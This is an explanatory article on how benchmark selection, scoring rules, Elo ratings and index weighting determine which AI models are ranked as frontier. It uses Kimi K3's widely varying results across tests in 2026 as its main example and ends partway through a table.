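# How the choice of benchmark decides which AI models count as frontier

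## What makes an AI model "frontier", and how are models compared?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. The term applies to large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write text and computer code, answer questions and operate other software. The term depends on how a model ranks against others, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing if newer models pass it.

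*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that "frontier" has no generally agreed definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, defined frontier models as highly capable models that might have abilities posing severe risks to public safety. Later definitions mostly compare models with one another. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit apply the term to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a looser rule for deciding who may join on its *Our mission* page. A model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on conventional benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities.

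The Forum's rule has the three parts a ranking needs: a measure (the benchmarks or risk assessments), a list of eligible models (those in wide use for a year) and a cut-off (beat them all). Changing any of these changes which models count as frontier. The Seoul wording, read literally, sets a cut-off that only the leader and its equals meet, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. In spring 2026, a list of eligible models limited to products on general sale would have left out Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest, which only selected organisations could use because the models were so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

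Writers most often call models "frontier" without saying how they measured them. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, names seven frontier models, including Mistral Large 3 from France and DeepSeek V4 from China. It doesn't name a test or say how far behind the leader a model can fall and still count as frontier. The omission matters because Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, came first, third or far behind depending on the test.

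Legislators have largely avoided ranking models by using training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators may establish with benchmarks among other tools (Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026). The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. Yet Article 3 defines the capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the EU is using a fixed threshold to approximate a relative standard. California's SB 53 (2025) relies on compute alone, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, according to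 Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, and so does the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that was under revision in November 2026, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time, both by including models that are far behind the frontier and by missing models that are near it. Maldonado cites a projection of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by 2030, most of which will be far behind the leading ones. Better training methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's models of the time fell below California's threshold.

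A compute threshold can move with the field. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a rule that would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model to date, though this still ranks models by the size of their training run and not by what they can do. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose an alternative. They would combine scores from several benchmarks into one weighted figure, set the threshold by the performance of a reference model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in their example) and revise the method every six months. They leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, as a matter of law, policy and risk. That seems right, because statistics can rank models, but how close to the top a model must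 be to count as frontier depends on what the label is for.

### How a test run becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tester gives each model the same tasks and scores its output by that rule. Some tasks are short questions with one right answer, while others take a model hundreds of steps. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, covers both kinds and shows how much the scoring rule can vary.

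Where an answer is simply right or wrong, the usual score is the pass rate on the first attempt, written pass@1. Each attempt counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the score is the average:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the total number of attempts. Testers often run each task several times because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, but they average the results, so a later success doesn't erase an earlier failure. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis runs it three times, which makes 198 attempts, so two extra successes raise a score by about one percentage point. For a model that succeeds about half the time, luck alone would typically shift the result by three or four points, even if every attempt were independent. A lead of a few points on a test this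 small is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

A legal memo or a market analysis has no single right answer, so graders use a rubric, a list of criteria that the work must meet. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis gives credit only when an answer meets all the criteria for its task. An answer that meets 12 out of 13 scores zero, though it would score 92% with partial credit. The two rules can rank models in opposite orders. With partial credit, a model that narrowly misses full marks on every task can beat a model that meets every criterion on some tasks and almost none on the rest. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the first model scores zero and ranks below the second.

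In pairwise comparison, a grader looks at two models' work on the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie, rather than giving each an absolute mark. A statistical procedure then turns the wins and losses into ratings. Artificial Analysis uses this method to grade presentation and depth of analysis in AA-Briefcase, its test based on business projects that run over several weeks.

The grader for both rubrics and pairwise comparisons is often another language model, which may favour work from its own family. Artificial Analysis therefore draws its judges for AA-Briefcase from panels of three models made by different developers. Changing a grader can also move scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grading model on three tests and corrected errors in another. Most models moved by less than a point on its overall index and the same models stayed on top, but one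 gained 2.7 points. That is more than the gap between first and third place in an earlier version of the index, where the leaders scored 50, 49 and 48, according to The Decoder's report on its release.

### What surrounds the model during a test

Testers always run a model inside a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits they put around it. In AA-Briefcase, the harness provides a computer without internet access, a tool for running code and at most 500 turns per task. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work across several business applications, has a limit of 50 turns. A model that works carefully over many turns may do well under the first limit but run out of turns under the second. Commercial products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are also harnesses, so a developer using its own product and an independent tester using a plain harness may accurately report different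 scores for the same model.

Many current models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. More effort usually brings better results at a higher cost. Leaderboards print the setting in brackets after the model's name, as "low", "high" or "max", and treat each setting almost as a separate model. The setting can change which of two models ranks higher, but headlines rarely mention it. In a chart that Simon Willison described on his weblog, DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 on low effort scored the same or less, while the Kimi K3 entry without the "low" label scored more.

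An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Customers can use other models only through a service run by the developer or a partner. This affects testing because an outsider can keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat a test on it years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only as a service.

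Benchmarks can also be open or closed. A private test is a benchmark whose tasks are kept secret to guard against contamination, which occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. AutomationBench-AA uses 657 private tasks, while the GDP.pdf tasks are available to download. Outsiders cannot check private tasks for errors, so they have to trust whoever keeps them.

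A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Testers then switch to harder tasks, which lowers scores. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 of its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50, although no model had become worse. Scores from different versions of a benchmark or index are therefore not comparable, even when the name stays the same. Tests are also replaced quickly. None of the six that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested in 2025 is among the nine in version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index.

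### The Elo scale

Ratings that come from pairwise comparisons usually appear on the Elo scale, which chess players have long used. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the probability that it wins a comparison between them is

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose that d is 100. Then 10^(−100/400) is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. A lead of 20 points gives only about 53%, though it can look decisive on a leaderboard.

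The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, because adding 500 to every rating would leave all the win probabilities unchanged. Whoever runs a ranking therefore has to choose a reference point. Artificial Analysis sets the scale for AA-Briefcase by giving GPT-5.5 at medium effort a rating of 1,000, and for GDPval-AA, another of its tests, by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort a rating of 1,600. A rating of 1,300 would be 300 points above the reference model on AA-Briefcase but 300 below it on GDPval-AA, so raw Elo ratings are not comparable across leaderboards.

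### Five kinds of measure

The rankings that people cite when they call a model frontier come from five kinds of measure, and each rests on different evidence.

- A weighted index is an average of several benchmark scores with weights that its maker has chosen, so its evidence is performance on that particular selection of tests.
- A latent-ability scale takes as its evidence the whole pattern of which models did well on which tests, and a statistical model then estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together; the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, joins 41 benchmarks in this way through the models that took more than one of them.
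- An arena is a site where people compare two models' answers to the same request, and its evidence is their votes, which are blind in the image and speech arenas that Artificial Analysis runs.
- An automation benchmark tests whether a model can complete whole pieces of paid or office work with software tools, and the evidence is the finished work, such as the state in which the model leaves simulated copies of Gmail or Salesforce.
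- A hard reasoning test consists of expert or novel problems built so that strong models still fail many of them, and it takes correct final answers as its evidence.

These measures overlap. An automation benchmark (AutomationBench-AA) and two hard reasoning tests (HLE-Diamond and CritPt) together make up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index score. When a model does well on both the index and one of these tests, part of the agreement comes from counting the same result twice.

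## How differently did the tests rank Kimi K3?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was larger than any earlier open-weight model. Its main rivals were also new. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol a week before, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results at the launch, and outside testers soon published their own. Most of those results date from the same ten days, so progress between tests cannot explain why they rank K3 so differently.

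Artificial Analysis (2026) posted an index score and results from three work tests on 17 July. It gave more detail on one of the tests, AA-Briefcase, in *Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, lists the rivals' scores on the index and on GDPval-AA. Notebookcheck reported the web-design scores from the voting site Arena in *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*, and 0dev reported Arena's text ranking in *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026). Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and The Decoder reported the result in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

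The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) worked out an unofficial score for the model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly from Moonshot's own figures.

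| Test | Tester or report | Date (2026) | Kimi K3 | Leaders | K3's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend (web design) | Arena, in Notebookcheck | 16 July | 1,679 | Fable 5 1,631; Sol 1,618 | 1st |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | Artificial Analysis | 17 July | 53% | no model higher | 1st |
| AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | Artificial Analysis | 21 July | 1,543 | Fable 5 1,574; Sol 1,501 | 2nd |
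| Intelligence Index v4.1 | Artificial Analysis | 17 July | 57 | Fable 5 60; Sol 59 | 3rd |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | Artificial Analysis | 17 July | 1,668 | Fable 5 1,760; Sol 1,743 | 3rd |
| Text Arena | Arena, in 0dev | 20–26 July | 1,485 | Claude models in the top six places | 11th |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | scaling01 | July | 155.5 | Fable 5 160 | behind several US models |
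| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI, in The Decoder | July | about 39% | close to 90% | far behind |
| ExploitBench (software exploits) | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | 32% | about 76% on average | far behind |
| ExploitBench, full code execution | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | far behind |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 on average | far behind |

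K3 is among the leading models in web design, office work and business automation, but clearly not in research mathematics or exploit development. These scores could all be accurate, since a model can be the best available at building web pages and still be poor at breaking into a browser.

### Differences in what the tests measure

The effect of what is graded is easiest to see inside AA-Briefcase, which combines separate grades for correctness, analysis and presentation. K3 met 51% of the correctness criteria, against 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. On analysis, K3 was about level with Fable 5, scoring 1,754 to Fable 5's 1,744. On presentation it scored 1,471, 189 points below Sol and also below Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that K3 beat comfortably overall. The models did the same projects under the same conditions, so the order probably changed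 because different qualities were being graded. A customer who cares mostly about polished slides would rank K3 lower than one who cares mostly about the reasoning.

Arena's two boards can be compared in a similar way, because both rank models by votes. On the web-design board, K3 came first in six of seven categories, while its predecessor had been only 18th. On the text board, which covers everything from creative writing to mathematics, K3 started in a tie for ninth place with Sol and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as 0dev reported. That was still above the standard version of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The text board also ranked the American models in a different order from the Artificial Analysis index, where Sol was second, a point behind Fable 5.

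FrontierMath tests work that voters can rarely judge. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a typical one as several hours' work for a researcher in the field, with the hardest taking days. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a definite answer, which earns one point or none. K3 scored about 39% on Tier 4, the hardest set. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) had earlier reported 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5. K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, according to scaling01. Yet K3 was comparable to GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index.

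One of the two parts of the cyber assessment was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The early milestones include making the program crash in the right place, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Neither K3 nor GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, reached the last milestone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the overall scores as 76.2% for the leading US models, 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

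In The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success there is weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-protected company.

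The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which could partly explain why the model is so good at ordinary programming but so weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have had few examples of that kind to copy. This wouldn't explain the result in mathematics, however. A general weakness on long chains of difficult reasoning would fit both results, but two subjects are limited evidence for it.

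### Differences in scale

A percentage shows a model's rank only when compared with other models' scores. K3's 53% on AutomationBench-AA was the best result of any model, while its 39% on FrontierMath was less than half of Fable 5's score. Scores can also differ widely between versions of one test. As of December, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page lists the model at 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

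Ranks have the opposite weakness, because they don't show how far apart the models scored. K3's first place in web design and third place on GDPval-AA sound further apart than they are. K3 leads Fable 5 by 48 points in web design, so by the usual Elo formula voters should prefer its web page about 57% of the time. It trails Fable 5 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, where graders should prefer its work about 37% of the time. On AA-Briefcase it trails by 31 points, which would mean a preference rate of about 46% if the test's combined rating behaves like an ordinary Elo score.

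The FrontierMath gap is more than four times the GDPval-AA gap after a rough conversion to the same units. A score of 39% means odds of about 0.64 to 1 of solving a problem, and 88% means odds of about 7.3 to 1. The higher odds are between 11 and 12 times the lower, which would be about 425 points on a scale where 400 points means tenfold odds. Solving a problem and beating an opponent are different events, so this figure shouldn't go into a table beside the Elo ratings. But the gap is large enough that the mathematics deficit is hard to dismiss as an effect of how Epoch AI reports its scores.

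Scoring rules can also make a small difference look large. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3 came first by a wide margin on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. On the share of individual criteria met, K3 led by 94.6% to 93.6%. If a task had 50 criteria and each was an independent trial, a model that met 94.6% of criteria would complete 6.2% of tasks perfectly, about two-thirds more than the 3.7% for a model that met 93.6%. Both ways of scoring are legitimate, and the strict rule reflects the fact that a lawyer may have no use for a memo with one serious mistake.

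### How much of the difference is noise

Chance and small changes in method could easily reorder the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 was two points behind Sol and three behind Fable 5, and one model's score moved by 2.7 points when Artificial Analysis updated its graders in August. K3's AA-Briefcase rating fell only from 1,547 to 1,543 in four days, but its AutomationBench-AA score rose from 53% in July to 58.3% on the December page. Chance alone would not normally produce a rise that large on 657 tasks, so the test or the service running the model had probably changed.

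Arena's ratings depend on which votes it counts. Fable 5 had 1,654 points on the web-design board on 19 June, according to Arena (2026), but 1,631 when K3 arrived. In between, Arena had recalculated Fable 5's coding score using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The 23-point drop was about half of K3's eventual lead, and K3's own score of 1,679 was still preliminary. K3 probably did rank first, but the size of its lead was less certain than the four-digit scores make it seem.

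A model's rank on the text leaderboard means even less by itself, because so many models have similar scores. In June, an earlier Moonshot model ranked 31st with 1,462 points, plus or minus five, and Arena (2026) put its possible rank between 23rd and 43rd. K3's move from ninth to 11th in its first week therefore doesn't indicate a decline.

The gaps in mathematics and exploit development are much too large for chance to explain. The older version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 had 48 private problems. If the current one is about as big, chance would typically move K3's score by seven points and Fable 5's by five, yet the scores are 49 points apart. On ExploitBench, a model that achieves full code execution 7% of the time would still fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty, so K3's true rate could be a little above zero, but hardly near the leaders' 49%. The ten runs of the network attack are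 weaker evidence, but one success against six suggests a real gap, and the average number of steps supports this.

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimate falls between these cases. scaling01 gave 90% intervals of 153.9 to 158.2 for K3 and 158 to 165 for Fable 5. These barely overlap, so K3 was very likely behind Fable 5. Its place among older models is less clear, because Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) and GPT-5.4 Pro (157.9) both fall within K3's interval.

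### Different rivals and conditions

The "leaders" in the table aren't always the same models, or the same versions of them. For the cyber tests, UK AISI and CAISI wanted to measure the most the US models could do, so they switched off the safeguards that normally make those models refuse to help customers with attacks. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. A ranking of the hacking help that the public could get in July might therefore have put K3 much higher.

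The institutes also ran only a selection of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study of other open-weight models, that its set-up probably underestimated those models slightly because it had made no special effort to draw out their best performance, but a slight underestimate would not close a gap of 44 percentage points.

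Settings differed on the other tests too. Artificial Analysis ran Sol at "max" effort, while Arena's July web design entry used Sol at "xhigh" inside OpenAI's Codex. K3 ran at maximum effort, the only setting Moonshot offered at launch. On AA-Briefcase it averaged 83 turns and nearly an hour per task, while Fable 5 averaged 67 turns and Sol 50. K3 might have ranked lower there if the models had been compared at equal time, although it also led AutomationBench-AA, where the limit is 50 turns.

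Later tests compared K3 with newer models. K3 came ninth in a November ranking of coding agents by Kotlin (2026). It solved 66.7% of tasks in the OpenCode harness, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.3% in Claude Code. K3, Mistral Large 4 and Qwen 3.8 Max all scored zero on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a tax-work test that requires an answer to satisfy 95% of a rubric. The best model passed 10.8% of attempts. K3's zero shows that it couldn't do the work to the required standard, but not how close it came or whether it was better than the other models that scored zero.

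## How does a weighted index turn many scores into one rank?

Kimi K3 came third in July on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Fable 5. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls this index the most popular benchmark for commenting on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis runs the tests, puts each result on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by the test's weight and adds up the products:

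index score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is a model's score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The weights add up to 1. Version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026, has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for long business projects | 15% |
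| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office tasks across several applications | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
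| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or decline when unsure | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from many fields | 10% |

The total doesn't show which categories a model did well in. In early November, Mistral Large 4 scored about 41 on knowledge work, 19 on coding, 13 on science and 32 in the general category, according to Raschka's gallery of model designs (2026). Its total was 26, the same as that of a model scoring 26 in every category. Mistral Large 4 would probably be better than such a model at office work and worse at physics.

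The top-ranked model has changed since version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index came out at the end of October. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58 points, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. IT之家 also listed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 at 32 each. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

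These rankings depend on the reasoning-effort setting. Opus 5.5 is at the top with a score of 58 at its maximum setting, but it loses 23 points at its low setting, which would put it at about 35, below Haiku 5.5. The cost per task also falls, from $10.04 to $0.98.

### How results become points

Most of the conversions are simple. A model that passes 60% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, gets 6 index points. AA-Briefcase is harder to fit in because it produces an Elo rating, which has no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with this formula:

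score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. An Elo of 1,500 gives (1,500 − 500) / 2,000, or 0.5. The test has a weight of 15%, so the model gets 7.5 index points. Each additional 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points, so a 400-point Elo lead adds 3.

The 2,000 in the formula works as a second weight. If Artificial Analysis had chosen 1,000, each Elo gap would count for twice as much, although the published weight would still be 15%. In July, Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 73 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which would be worth only 0.55 index points by today's formula. HLE-Diamond has a smaller weight, 10%, but Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, a difference worth 3.1 index points. How much a test affects the order depends on its weight and on how widely the models' scores differ.

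The formula could also let one company's release affect another company's index score, because Elo ratings change as new models join the comparisons. Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model enters the index. The rating on the model's own page can keep changing, so category scores calculated from that page may not average exactly to the official total, as Raschka warns.

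The index includes two scores from AA-Omniscience. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, has a weight of 10%. The non-hallucination rate has a weight of 5% and is 100% minus the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. In January, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. With today's weights, Gemini would get 5.4 + 0.6 = 6.0 points and Opus 4.3 + 2.1 = 6.4. But Gemini led by 13 to 10 on the test's own net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The two methods rank the models differently because they penalise wrong answers by different amounts.

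The types of input a model accepts can also affect its score. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, and 272 of them include an image. A model that can't process images receives only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. If it got every image question wrong, it could earn at most 7.3 of the 10 points available.

### When do the weights decide the order?

Suppose that two models, P and Q, have these scores:

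| Model | Work and coding | Science and general knowledge | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Q | 50 | 58 | 54 |

P leads by a point if the two halves count equally. If w is the share of the weight on work and coding, the totals are

P = 70w + 40(1 − w)

Q = 50w + 58(1 − w)

P and Q tie when 38w = 18, where w is the share of weight on agent and coding tests, or about 0.47. P leads above that share and Q leads below it, so moving three percentage points of weight can change the winner. The real index moved more than that between versions 4.1 and 4.2, when the weight on agent and coding tests fell from 58% to 50%. P would have led in both versions, but its lead would have shrunk from four points to one with no change in either model's scores.

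Weights can't help a model that is no better than its rival on any test. If P scores at least as high as Q on every test, the difference between their totals is

w₁(p₁ − q₁) + w₂(p₂ − q₂) + … + wₙ(pₙ − qₙ)

If no weight is negative, no term in this sum is negative, so P can't rank below Q. Changing the weights can reverse the order only when each model beats the other on at least one test.

At the launch of version 5.0, no model led all nine tests. IT之家 reported that Opus 5.5 was first on FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, while GPT-6 Astra was first on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, so an index that counted only that test would have ranked a Chinese model first.

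A moderate change of weights would not have brought K3.1 Pro level with Opus 5.5. Suppose K3.1 Pro was ten points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had 10% of the weight. Since K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind overall, it must have averaged about 14.4 points behind on the other tests. Terminal-Bench would then have needed about 59% of the weight for the two models to tie. Anyone who objects that other weights would change the order therefore has a much stronger case if they specify those weights and explain why someone might want them.

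Artificial Analysis itself publishes alternative indexes for six professional fields. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in the work. AutomationBench-AA currently makes up 5% of the law index and 35% of the strategy and operations index. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Fable 5 led all six indexes when they launched in July, as well as two older ones for agents and coding. Claude Opus 4.8 was second in six of the eight and GPT-5.5 in the other two.

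The lower places changed more. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in five of the professional fields, but DeepSeek V4 Pro beat it in strategy and operations. So the choice of weights hardly affected which model came first in early July, but it mattered a good deal for which open-weight model came out best. The indexes draw largely on the same tests, however, so the eight first places are not independent evidence. If those tests all miss a weakness in Fable 5, reweighting them won't reveal it.

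### Why not just count wins?

A weighted average assumes that a ten-point lead means the same on every test. This is doubtful when one test gives partial credit and another gives none. Counting wins avoids the assumption by ranking one model above another if it scores higher on most of the tests. But this method sometimes produces no ranking, as in the following example.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
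|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 55 | 58.3 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60.0 |
| C | 52 | 60 | 65 | 59.0 |

A beats B on tests 1 and 3, B beats C on tests 1 and 2, and C beats A on tests 2 and 3, so the ranking goes in a circle. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, and it can also happen when three voters rank three candidates.

An average always gives an order, because it reduces each model's scores to a single number, and a ranking by a single number can't be circular. In the example it puts B first, C second and A last, even though A beats B on two of the three tests. If Test 1 counted twice, A would move from last to first, with 63.8 points to B's 60.0 and C's 57.3. The average prevents circular rankings by relying on the size of the gaps between scores and on the weights, both of which counting wins was meant to avoid.

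### How stable are rankings that combine many tests?

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method can look superior for reasons other than being better. They found that choosing different tasks from several test collections popular at the time could significantly change the relative performance of methods. They also pointed out that every benchmark reflects a view about what is important, which can bias the direction of a whole field.

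In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt compared benchmarks to elections, with models as candidates and tests as voters. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in voting theory, applies to systems that combine only ranks. It implies that any such system meeting a few basic fairness conditions can be sensitive to irrelevant candidates, so adding a third model may reverse the order of the first two. Systems that average fixed scores avoid this problem, which is one reason for Artificial Analysis to freeze its Elo ratings.

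Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more the tests within a benchmark disagreed about the order of the models, the more the overall ranking moved when the tests were changed in ways that should not have mattered. Nine tests that all ranked models in the same order would give a very stable index, but eight of them would add nothing to the ranking. Tests that disagree add information, but they also make the result depend more on how they are combined.

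*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) goes further and objects to aggregate scores in general, because they depend on the benchmark as well as the system and so don't estimate what the system can do. The paper contrasts them with methods that estimate properties of both the system and each question, then use these together to predict performance. A score of 58 does mean very little in isolation, but the criticism applies less to a comparison of two models tested on the same benchmark.

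In 2026 the blogger datamager studied the Artificial Analysis index using old copies of its leaderboard from four periods. A change of version moved the published scores by about 30% on average and by up to 50% for the worst-hit model. The 2026 revisions often changed the order of the models too, which wouldn't have happened if every score had fallen by the same proportion.

### What did the revisions change?

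Artificial Analysis launched version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026. It dropped MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming) because the tests had become too easy. According to VentureBeat, AI companies had long cited these tests in their marketing. When the leading models all score near the maximum on a test, it has almost no influence on their order, even though it keeps its official weight. On AIME 2025, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.68%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Even with a weight of 10%, that difference would have added only 0.02 points to the gap between their index scores.

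The replacements were GDPval-AA (professional tasks), AA-Omniscience and CritPt. Under version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shared first place, three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, according to Aigazine. Under version 4.0, GPT-5.2 led, Opus 4.5 came second and Gemini 3 Pro fell to third, although the margins were small enough that a little noise could have changed the order.

Version 4.1, in June, had larger effects. It removed IFBench, a saturated test of following instructions, and replaced three other tests with new versions. It also raised the weight of agent tasks from 25% to 34%. The table compares five models' April scores, from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), with the scores Artificial Analysis (2026) gave when it announced the new version.

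| Model | Score, v4.0 | Points behind GPT-5.5 | Score, v4.1 | Points behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 3 | 46 | 9 |
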